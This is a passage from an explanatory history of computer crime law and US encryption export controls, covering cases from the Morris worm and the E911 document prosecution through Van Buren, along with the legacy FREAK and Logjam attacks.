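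Morris's second argument was that he had permission to use the Internet. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and could send mail to other machines or look up their users, so he argued that at worst he had exceeded his authorization. The court replied that he had not used the mail and lookup programs in any way related to "their intended function", but had found holes in them that let him into other computers. He had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. The intended-function test gave courts one way to decide what "without authorization" meant when an owner had published no rules.

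The act therefore lagged less than GAO had feared, and covered a kind of attack that hardly anyone had discussed when Congress passed the act. The ruling did make unintended damage a felony. I think that was reasonable in Morris's case, since he knew that extra copies could crash a machine and deliberately made the worm hard to remove. But the ruling also applied to anyone who entered a computer out of curiosity and accidentally cost its owner $1,000. Kerr notes that later defendants made the same argument about damage, and that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected it in 1996.

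### The 911 document

While Morris's case went through the courts, prosecutors in Chicago and Atlanta were investigating break-ins at BellSouth, the telephone company for nine south-eastern states. In 1988 Robert Riggs, a member of a hacker group called the Legion of Doom, had entered a company computer through an account with no password. He copied a text file about enhanced 911, which routes emergency calls and shows the operator where the caller is. In January 1989 he sent the file to Craig Neidorf, a University of Missouri student who co-edited *Phrack*, an electronic newsletter about hacking and the telephone system. Neidorf removed the names, telephone numbers and non-disclosure notice, cut the text by more than half and published it in February.

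The U.S. Department of Justice (1990) announced charges against both men a year later. Ira Raphaelson, the US attorney in Chicago, said that nobody should lose their life or suffer severe injury because hackers had compromised emergency networks. Prosecutors alleged that *Phrack*'s readers could use the file to get into the 911 system and halt it, and that Legion of Doom members had already tampered with call routing. If the prosecutors were right, waiting for an attack would have been reckless. But the announcement described the file as a "computer program that controlled and maintained the E911 system", when it was an administrative document.

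*Legion of Doom Indictments (Chicago Members, Jolnet Shutdown)* (Godwin, 1990) transcribes the charges, which included wire fraud and moving stolen property worth at least $5,000 across state lines. Three other counts used the 1986 act's clause on password trafficking, which the Senate committee had wanted courts to read broadly. In June 1990 prosecutors dropped those three counts and added more for wire fraud. Neidorf then faced ten felony counts and up to 65 years in prison.

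The first indictment valued the document at $79,449. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that grew out of these cases, later published BellSouth's calculation in *Why the BellSouth E911 Document Cost $79,000 to Produce* (1991).

| What BellSouth counted | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing, typing, editing, printing and mailing | $17,099 |
| A workstation, a terminal and a printer | $37,850 |
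| Software | $24,500 |
| Total | $79,449 |

Nearly four-fifths of the total was the full price of a computer system that the company could go on using for other work. By the time of the trial, the government had reduced its figure to $23,900. The defence found two pamphlets about the 911 system that anyone could order by telephone from Bellcore, the telephone companies' joint research firm, for $13 and $21. When shown the pamphlets in court, the BellSouth employee responsible for the document agreed that they contained more information than *Phrack* had printed. The prosecutors had used the cost of producing the document to measure the harm that publishing it could do.

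On 23 July 1990, the day the trial opened, Judge Nicholas Bua (1990) refused to dismiss the charges in *United States v. Riggs*. EFF had argued that the constitution's guarantee of free speech protected Neidorf as a publisher. Bua answered that the cases it relied on concerned information that publishers had obtained lawfully, whereas the indictment alleged that Neidorf knew the file was stolen and had joined in the scheme. He also confirmed his earlier ruling that confidential information on a computer could count as "goods, wares, or merchandise" under the stolen property statute. That ruling closed much of the gap that had frustrated prosecutors in the 1970s, without a new law.

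The case then collapsed at trial. Dorothy Denning, who described the trial in *The United States vs. Craig Neidorf* (1991), was an expert witness for the defence, so her account is partisan, but the prosecutors' decision to drop the case supports it. BellSouth routinely stamped its non-disclosure notice on every new document. Bellcore's security staff had known since October 1988 that the file was publicly available on a computer in Illinois, yet nobody reported it to the Secret Service until July 1989, when the companies called it dangerous. On the fifth day, Denning and another defence expert went through the file paragraph by paragraph with William Cook, the lead prosecutor, and showed him where each part had already appeared in print. Cook dropped all the charges. According to *U.S. Drops Computer Case Against Student* (1990), he said the government had learned that much of the material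 was public.

Neidorf and his family had spent $100,000 on the trial. Denning blamed the prosecutors for relying on the victim's employees as technical experts, and thought neutral experts might have prevented the indictment. She was less comfortable with *Phrack*, which she thought seemed to encourage break-ins, although professional journals had published information at least as useful to an intruder.

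Prosecutors plainly overreached in the case against the publisher, but not in the case against the thief, Riggs. He and two others had pleaded guilty in Atlanta in June to the BellSouth break-in, as BCS Update's *Trouble on Electronic Frontier* (1990) reported.

### Steve Jackson Games

The same document led the Secret Service to a company in Austin, Texas, that published books, magazines and games. Loyd Blankenship, an employee, ran a bulletin board called Phoenix from his home. The 911 file was on Phoenix. Blankenship had also asked other hackers to send him passwords, apparently encrypted, for a scheme to decipher them. He helped to run his employer's bulletin board, Illuminati, which had 365 users.

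On 1 March 1990 agents searched the company and took three computers, more than 300 disks and the draft of a book called *GURPS Cyberpunk*, due out within weeks. The company sued, and Judge Sam Sparks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled three years later in *Judge's Decision in SJ Games vs. Secret Service*. Sparks accepted the agents' concern that Blankenship might have stored the file or the passwords at work and could have deleted them if the agents had asked first as legitimate. He also upheld the search warrant, though he called its preparation "simply sloppy" and listed the $79,449 valuation among its factual errors.

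He criticized Timothy Foley, the agent in charge, mainly for not investigating the company at all. Foley had read a printout in which the bulletin board greeted callers to "the secret computer system of the Illuminati", and the evidence strongly suggested that he mistook a games publisher's joke for a hackers' meeting place. A few hours' work would have shown him that the company was a publisher. Foley, who was a lawyer, had never heard of the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 statute that restricts the seizure of material someone is preparing to publish.

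The day after the raid, he knew he was holding a publisher's manuscripts, and he admitted that the agents could have copied everything and returned it within eight days at most. The agents kept most of it until late June. The company was already short of cash and let eight employees go. Sparks also found that agents had read and deleted private email, though the Secret Service denied it.

Sparks awarded the company $8,781 for expenses and $42,259 for lost profits, plus $1,000 to each of the five plaintiffs, for a total of $56,040 before legal fees. Steve Jackson, the owner, had put the cost of the raid at $125,000, but Sparks did not believe the company's accountant and noted that publicity from the raid had increased sales after 1990. He rejected the claim that seizing unread mail was an illegal interception, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994, according to History of Information.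 When Sparks ruled, prosecutors had charged nobody, including Blankenship, as a result of the search.

The agents overreached in how they carried out the search, since the anti-hacking statute did not require them to empty a publisher's office. Older privacy laws provided a remedy, but it came three years later and covered less than half of the losses the owner claimed.

### Operation Sundevil

The largest raids came from Operation Sundevil, a separate investigation run from Arizona. In *Computer Search Warrants Executed in Various Cities Across The Nation* (1990), the United States Attorney's Office in Phoenix announced that, after a two-year inquiry, 150 Secret Service agents, with state and local police, had carried out about 27 search warrants on 7 and 8 May. The Los Angeles Times' *House Searched in Hacker Investigation* quoted a Secret Service official who counted 24 warrants in 16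 cities. Agents seized about 40 computers and 23,000 disks.

Officials suspected people of ordinary crimes, namely using stolen credit card numbers and long-distance telephone codes, and estimated that losses might run to millions of dollars. The Arizona officials worried that computer abuse might become the typical white-collar crime of the 1990s. Denning thought the worm had also pushed the authorities to act, along with a group of German hackers who broke into unclassified American defence computers and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

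The raids produced no arrests for computer crime. *Government Targets Computer Hackers* reported three arrests, in Chicago, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, for unrelated offences. When Denning wrote in early 1991, prosecutors had not charged most of the people whose equipment the government held after these and related searches. Agents had seized some items with little bearing on any crime, including a telephone answering machine.

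The lack of quick arrests proves little, since investigators needed time to read 23,000 disks. The suspected frauds were real harms that existing laws covered. The damage came from agents taking whole machines and keeping them, which could shut down a business or a bulletin board whose users were not suspects. Denning accepted that agents often had to take a complete system, because they could not search it on the spot and needed the originals as evidence. She proposed that courts make them give the owner copies within a fixed time, perhaps a week or a month.

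Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, set up EFF in July 1990 in response to these cases. It paid for the legal arguments in Neidorf's defence that Bua rejected, and it celebrated the judgment in *Steve Jackson Games Wins Lawsuit Against U.S. Secret Service* (1993). Congress had passed the 1984 and 1986 acts almost unopposed, but from 1990 there was an organised group to object to such laws.

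### Forgery by password

British prosecutors had already lost a hacking case because the law had no suitable offence. In late 1984 and early 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used home computers to get into Prestel, a British Telecom service that sent pages of information and messages to customers over telephone lines. One account they used had ten 2s as its identification number and 1234 as its password. They reached Prince Philip's message box.

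English law had no offence of entering a computer without permission, so prosecutors charged the two men with forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 made it a crime to create a false "instrument", a term that included a disc, tape or other device that stored information electronically. It also treated fooling a machine like fooling a person. The prosecutors argued that when the men sent someone else's number and password, the part of Prestel's computer that received them briefly became a forged instrument.

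A jury convicted both men in 1986, and the judge fined them a few hundred pounds each. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions the next year, and in April 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in *R v Gold and Schifreen*. The judges held that recording or storing information meant keeping it for a lasting period, but Prestel's computer kept the number and password only while it checked them, then erased them. Lord Lane, who had presided in the Court of Appeal, said that the men had got in by a trick, which was not a crime, and that Parliament could make it one if it wished.

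The law had clearly lagged behind the technology, and the courts refused to stretch an old statute to cover hacking. As a result, for more than two years a British hacker who only looked around a system was probably committing no offence.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended three new offences in October 1989. It argued that entry alone should be punished, whether or not the information was secret, because an owner who discovers an intruder has to check the whole system. Whatever the intruder meant to do, nobody can take his word that he changed nothing. The worm supports this argument, since it left the files at Ames and Livermore intact and still cost the two laboratories $172,500 by their own estimates, mostly in staff time.

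Michael Colvin, a Conservative member of Parliament, put the proposals into a bill, which became the Computer Misuse Act in June 1990 and took effect in August. The first offence was unauthorized access, with a maximum of six months in prison. The second was unauthorized access with intent to commit a more serious crime, and the third was unauthorized modification of a computer's contents. The second and third each carried up to five years.

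The access offence applied to anyone who made a computer do anything in order to get into a program or data, knowing they had no permission. They did not have to succeed, so a wrong guess at a password was enough. The modification offence was narrower in one respect, because prosecutors had to prove that the accused meant to impair the computer, its programs or its data, or to keep people out. It covered employees as well as strangers. The two countries therefore treated the same conduct quite differently in late 1990.

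| Conduct | US federal law | Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager reads patients' records at a private hospital | No offence | Up to six months |
| He tries passwords but never gets in | Unclear, probably no offence | Up to six months |
| An employee with a valid account wipes the company's files | Usually no offence | Up to five years |
| A student releases a worm that he expects to be harmless, and it crashes machines | Up to five years | Up to six months, or five years if he meant to impair them |

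The British act did better on lag, because it covered insiders who destroyed data and protected private computers whatever they held. It could also overreach, as the first two rows show, because it set no minimum loss and made no exception for someone who did no harm. Its low maximum sentence limited the punishment a curious teenager could face in such a case.

Denning recommended that the United States consider a similar range of offences. She also wanted unauthorized entry to be at most a misdemeanour if the damage was slight and the owner had ignored basic security standards, though she admitted such standards would be hard to set. Parliament attached no such condition, so the law protected an account with the password 1234 as much as any other.

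## Export limits on encryption, 1991 to 2000, and what they left behind

While Congress and Parliament were making computer break-ins a crime, American export rules discouraged software companies from selling encryption, one of the best defences against them. In 1991 a company usually needed an arms licence to sell it abroad. By the end of 2000 the government had dropped most of these controls.

### Forty bits

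In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Companies could export mass-market programs after a quick review if the programs used one of two ciphers that RSA owned, with keys of no more than 40 bits. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau doubted that the 40-bit limit pleased either side (*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000). A personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month, too short a time to protect a company's plans. But even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record.

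A National Academies committee looked for the analysis behind the 40-bit limit and found none. The committee thought the number was most likely a political compromise.

A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so how long it protects a message depends on how fast an attacker can test them. In January 1996 a student at MIT tested about 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 graphics computer. Trying every key at that rate would take about 15 days, and the student found the right one after eight days.

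In July 1998 EFF unveiled a machine, built for less than $250,000, only to search for encryption keys. EFF said it could test more than 88 billion keys a second, while its designers put the figure at more than 92 billion on a page now on the website of the chip company Rambus. At 90 billion a second, the machine would try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

| Key length | Possible keys | All keys at 830,000 a second (1996) | All keys at 90 billion a second (1998) |
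|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 46 billion years | 430,000 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, in half the time given. By luck, EFF's machine had to try only about a quarter of the keys to break a message encrypted with DES, which has 56-bit keys, and it took 56 hours. Six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers, working over the Internet, reached 245 billion keys a second and broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF (1999)). At 90 billion keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 120 billion billion years.

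The 1992 deal also limited public keys to 512 bits. A public key of that length is much weaker than the number suggests, because it contains a very large number from which an attacker can calculate the private key far more quickly than by guessing. By Diffie and Landau's conversion, a 64-bit secret key is roughly as strong as a 650-bit public key, so a 512-bit public key was weaker than a 64-bit secret key.

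### Weaker products at home

No law limited the encryption Americans could use among themselves. But American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product meant marketing and supporting both. Many companies therefore sold everyone the version they could export.

The web browser Netscape Navigator came in a boxed version with keys of up to 128 bits and a version with 40-bit keys that anyone could download. Most Americans downloaded the 40-bit version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Academies' committee expected many would not.

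In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The message was a sample order to Netscape's online shop, with a made-up name and address. He pointed out that many people could get that much computing power.

The rules also made it harder for American companies to secure their foreign offices. One multinational told the committee that intruders had apparently copied papers and computer files at a support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the site belonged to a Chinese company, which made a licence for strong encryption hard to get. The State Department and the NSA claimed control even over products that had no encryption but included a slot where the customer could add it.

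### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined well-known methods with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the Internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason.

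Meanwhile, MIT Press had published a book containing PGP's complete source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It chose a typeface that made the pages easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suspected that this was why the investigation ended, since it is hard to prosecute someone for exporting a program that foreigners can order from a bookshop.

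In 1993 the government offered stronger encryption in return for a way to read it. The Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both. With each call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it. The chip at the other end would not work unless the block passed a check.

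In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, showed that this check was only 16 bits long. Someone could feed a chip random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts, and an ordinary computer could easily do that. The block would be useless to the government, so a criminal with some technical skill could have made calls with the chip's 80-bit protection without the government being able to listen in.

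The flaw was embarrassing but was probably not why the chip failed. The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard, but few people bought it. Companies and civil liberties groups objected to giving the government their keys at all.

### The 1996 report

Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the whole policy. The 16-member committee included several former officials, and its chair had been a senior State Department official under Reagan. Many opponents of the controls expected the committee to back the government.

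A National Academies committee found that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996) relayed its recommendations to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. The first was that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. The fourth was that export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". The committee thought that products using DES should be easy to export.

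Thirteen committee members had security clearances and saw classified material. They concluded that people could judge the policy without knowing the details. Inman had relied on the opposite view in 1980, when, as NSA director, he told Congress about damage he could not describe in public. The committee did not say that the secret cases were false.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, but the new regulations denied encryption software three protections that Commerce usually gave exporters. Under the usual rules, officials had to consider whether foreigners already sold something equivalent, exporters could challenge a refusal before a judge, and software that was already public was exempt. Some of the State Department's licensing staff also moved to Commerce, so many saw it as the same system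 run by a different department.

In 1997 and 1998, the administration also let companies export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for the idea behind Clipper. It dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key, and relaxed the rules for keys of up to that length, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

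### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code, instructions in English, and a paper about the program. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper had never needed one.

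Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. She later held that the State Department's licensing rules, and then the Commerce Department's, were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission to publish. American courts rarely allow such restraints. The Justice Department's lawyers had reached a similar conclusion about cryptographic ideas in 1978.

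On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the trial judge's ruling that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. If they referred an application to the president, there was no deadline for a decision, and no court could review the final decision. The opinion also noted an oddity in the rules, which let people export source code printed on paper but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk.

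The government asked for a rehearing in June. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel had also held that a court could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products, so the ruling affected controls on much more than Snuffle. On 30 September, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999).

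The larger panel never heard the case. The government issued new regulations in January 2000, and in April the court sent it back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 she ruled that he lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. So the best-known ruling that source code is speech has not bound any court since September 1999.

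The second case has held up better. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of them needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for an electronic copy. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read.

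But the Sixth Circuit gave code less protection than Patel had. Because source code also makes a computer do something, the government could regulate the code if it showed that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce that harm. The judges recognized that national security could outweigh free speech, but they did not decide whether it did here and sent the case back to the lower court to consider under the new rules. Lawyers who argue about whether an AI model's weights are speech therefore have a precedent on source code, but no final appellate ruling on whether the old encryption controls were lawful.

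### January 2000

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would largely abandon the limits. Under the new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor. A company could export a "retail" product, meaning one sold widely and without much customization, after a single technical review. If it heard nothing for 30 days, it could ship. The rules for other products depended more on the buyer, and selling to foreign governments remained harder than selling to businesses.

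In 1999, Shari Steele, EFF's legal director, complained that officials would still have to review source code before anyone could export it. The final rules were looser than she expected, and someone who posted free source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department.

The government kept control over exports of equipment for protecting large communications networks, which did not count as retail. This equipment mattered most to the NSA because national networks were its main targets. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports to member states and close partners, and in July the United States dropped its licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

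### Why the controls collapsed

The export controls lasted nine years after the encryption program PGP came out in 1991, so copying alone does not explain why they ended. No licence could bring back a program once it was on the Internet, but a program that people had to find, install and learn was no substitute for encryption built into a browser or operating system. Large companies also rarely relied on software with no established supplier. Most people got their software from companies such as Microsoft, which could not ignore the rules as an anonymous uploader could.

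Copying mattered more later in the decade, when businesses adopted open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Foreign programmers could easily add encryption to an American operating system exported without it. No single manufacturer was responsible for open-source software, so the government had nobody to license.

Foreign competition was weaker than the industry claimed, at least at first. A survey by the company Trusted Information Systems counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Academies' committee also read the brochures of some foreign products and found poor designs, such as a British product that accepted a single character as a key. The committee had no reason to think American products were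 better on average. Losing customers to foreign companies was a real threat, but in 1996 it was still mostly a prediction.

Commerce explains more of the change. The web created millions of customers who wanted to send credit card numbers safely, and companies wanted to serve them wherever they lived. Congress took up the cause with a bill to loosen the controls. Early versions did not have enough votes to override a presidential veto, but in 1999 one passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote when Gore made his announcement. Diffie and Landau noted that he was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support, and that changing the regulations let the administration keep powers that a new law might have removed.

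The lawsuits probably shaped the new rules more than they forced the change. The government had lost before the panel in May, but a rehearing might have reversed that, and the court had not yet granted one when Gore spoke. The special treatment for source code dealt with what Bernstein and Junger were suing over, and it helped the government avoid a Supreme Court ruling. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* gives much of the credit to a coordinated campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts, which fits both the lawsuits and the pressure in Congress.

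The United States also had less public reasons to relax its export limits. European governments learned of an American interception network called Echelon, suspected commercial spying, and lost interest in limiting encryption. The Pentagon wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build in strong encryption.

### The case that the controls worked

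Senior officials had told the committee that they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they did not expect to stop it forever. They also wanted to use licence applications to learn about new products and influence them. The policy had some success by that standard. The committee found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. The controls had clearly held back sales by American companies, which accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, and very few foreign companies had filled the gap.

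Diffie and Landau, who thought the export controls had become a Cold War relic, wrote that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. That is a generous assessment, because for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so the controls had little to delay. They faced their first serious test in the 1990s, when they delayed strong encryption in browsers and operating systems by several years.

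Even that estimate is uncertain, because few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to buy it. The committee thought the low use abroad came from a mixture of the controls and a general lack of interest in security. The controls could not affect major powers, which designed their own ciphers. The delay must have mattered most for smaller governments, companies and individuals, and only the NSA knows how much intelligence it gained as a result.

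### FREAK and Logjam

The delay also did harm that people overlooked in the 1990s. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a cipher. Designers in the 1990s added weak "export-grade" options so that American software could talk to the versions sold abroad. After the rules changed in 2000, many servers still offered these options to support old software.

On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. It used bugs in many browsers that let an attacker on the connection request export-grade encryption, which modern browsers did not request themselves. The server then answered with a 512-bit key, and the browser accepted it. Servers usually kept the same key until they were restarted, so an attacker who cracked it could read the traffic he intercepted from every vulnerable browser. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back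 to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers had cracked the key for the NSA's own website for about $100. This let them insert content into the site but did not get them into the agency's network.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the Internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak option, as did 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domains. Within a week the share had fallen to 6.5 per cent among those servers, but only to 8.5 per cent among the popular domains. Those still exposed on 10 March included the sites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

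The same year, the Logjam attack exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself, so it could trick even browsers without FREAK's bugs. It targeted another way of agreeing on a key, in which both computers do arithmetic with a large prime number. The export version limited that prime to 512 bits, and most servers used the same few primes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report that after a week of computing on each of the two most common primes, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They found that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular, about 45,000, were vulnerable, and that 92 per cent of those used one of the two primes.

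These figures measure exposure, since the attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The programmers who wrote the bugs and the administrators who never switched off an obsolete setting were also to blame. But the weak modes existed only because of the export rules, and they still endangered Americans and foreigners fifteen years after the government relaxed those rules.

### What remains

Encryption is still on the export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that replaced the Cold War system for coordinating export controls, agreed in 1998 to lift controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Each member decides for itself how to apply the shared list. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), Ruohonen and Kimppa found that some American rules on encryption exports were still in force, though the trend was towards relaxing them. In 2021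 the Commerce Department dropped the notification requirement for published encryption source code that uses standard methods.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list, partly because repressive governments were buying such programs to spy on people. When the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the change in 2015, security companies protested loudly. Ruohonen and Kimppa thought the wording vague and warned that the controls might also affect academic research on computer security.

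## How the anti-hacking law grew and how it applies to AI agents

Congress widened the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) while the government was giving up its limits on encryption. The 1986 version covered government and bank computers, and crimes that involved machines in at least two states. By 2008 it covered nearly every computer connected to the Internet, and Congress still had not defined "authorization".

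### Four amendments

In 1994 Congress let people sue over losses caused by a violation. It also rewrote the damage offence to cover sending a harmful program or command. The offence no longer required breaking in, so prosecutors could charge an employee who used a valid account to wipe his company's files.

Congress made the largest change in 1996, when it replaced the term "Federal interest computer" with "protected computer", meaning any machine used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. It also extended the offence of reading financial records to information of any kind, as long as the intruder's connection crossed a state line. The law now also protected the privacy of medical records at private hospitals, which the 1986 act had not covered.

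Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act extended the law to computers abroad whose use affected American commerce. It also raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of intentional damage from five years to ten. In 2008 Congress dropped the condition about state lines and made it a felony to damage ten or more computers in a year, intentionally or recklessly, even if the owners lost little money. Congress also let courts confiscate an offender's equipment, a penalty it had left out in 1986.

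The law's definition of a "protected computer" now includes any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", as Judge Milan Smith (2026) summarized it for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, and so it covers an ordinary phone.

| Conduct | 1986 act | After 1996 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager reads records at a private hospital in another state | No offence | Up to one year | Up to one year |
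| He does the same at a hospital in his own state | No offence | Usually no offence | Up to one year |
| An employee with a valid account wipes the company's files | Usually no offence | Up to five years | Up to ten years |
| An intruder damages files by accident | Up to five years | Up to one year | Up to one year |

The sentences for damage assume a first offence and a loss that meets the legal threshold, which has usually been $5,000 since 1996. The last row shows an amendment that made the law more lenient. The Second Circuit held in Robert Morris's appeal over his 1988 worm that unintended damage was a felony, but Congress later made it a misdemeanour unless the intruder was reckless.

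The amendments fixed most of the gaps that critics had found in the 1986 act. They also made it more harmful to leave "authorization" undefined, because the word now determined what people could lawfully do on almost any machine. The right to sue made this worse, because companies used the CFAA against former employees and competitors and had reason to argue for a broad reading. If a court accepted that reading, prosecutors could use it too, since the civil and criminal parts of the act share their wording.

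### Breaking the rules of a website

In 2006 Lori Drew, a woman in Missouri, helped create a MySpace profile for a fictional teenage boy. The profile was used to befriend and then insult Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbour, who killed herself. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that applied. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged Drew under the CFAA. They argued that MySpace's terms required truthful information, so anyone who lied on a profile was using the site without authorization.

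A jury rejected the felony charges in November 2008 but convicted Drew of three misdemeanours. Judge George Wu overturned the verdict the next year. He reasoned that if deliberately breaching a website's terms were enough for a conviction, site owners would be writing the criminal law, and a person who lied about his age on a dating site would be a criminal. Missouri had meanwhile changed its harassment law to cover electronic messages, which dealt with the harm directly.

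Employers' rules raised the same problem. David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive recruiting firm, and persuaded former colleagues to download confidential lists of candidates for a rival business. The colleagues had valid passwords, but company policy forbade them to use the database for that purpose. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that they had not exceeded their authorized access. It warned against turning an anti-hacking statute into "an expansive misappropriation statute", a phrase quoted in Smith's opinion. But after the firm cancelled the colleagues' accounts, they had borrowed a current employee's password, and in 2016 the same court upheld Nosal's conviction for that.

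Aaron Swartz's case was harder. Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for open access to research, connected a laptop to MIT's network in 2010 and downloaded more than four million articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals. MIT let visitors use its network, which gave them access to JSTOR. But Swartz automated the downloads, which broke JSTOR's rules, and when JSTOR and MIT blocked his laptop, he changed its network addresses and continued. He eventually left the laptop in a wiring cupboard. JSTOR settled with him and did not want him prosecuted.

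Carmen Ortiz, the US attorney in Boston, announced charges against Aaron Swartz in 2011, saying that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". Her office later raised the counts from four to thirteen, with a theoretical maximum of decades in prison, but offered to recommend about six months if he pleaded guilty. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial.

Evading a block looks more like breaking in than lying on a profile does, so the charge had some basis. Prosecutors overreached more in bringing so many counts, with such long potential sentences, for copying articles that Swartz was entitled to read one at a time. That June, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden, who as a congressman had sponsored the modest computer crime bill of 1983, introduced "Aaron's Law". It would have limited the meaning of "unauthorized access" to getting around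 a technical barrier. Congress never voted on it.

### Gates up or down

In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a number plate in a police database for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the ruling, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it, and a bad motive does not turn permitted entry into a crime. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu's commentary for a Harvard law journal, calls this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

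The 1986 wording was unclear on this point, and the question took 35 years to settle. The court still left open whether a limit on access must be technical, like a password, or can also be a contract term.

Similarly, in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by copying public profiles from LinkedIn. But a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Websites could therefore use contract law to protect themselves without making their visitors criminals.

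In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning testing a system for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to improve safety. It also ruled out cases based only on embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work. The department warned that calling something research would not by itself prevent charges, for example if someone looked for flaws in order to extort money from the owners.

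The policy is useful to researchers but weaker than a change in the statute, because it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. Congress widened the act four times between 1994 and 2008, and by 2022 it had not narrowed the central offence.

### A worm from Manila

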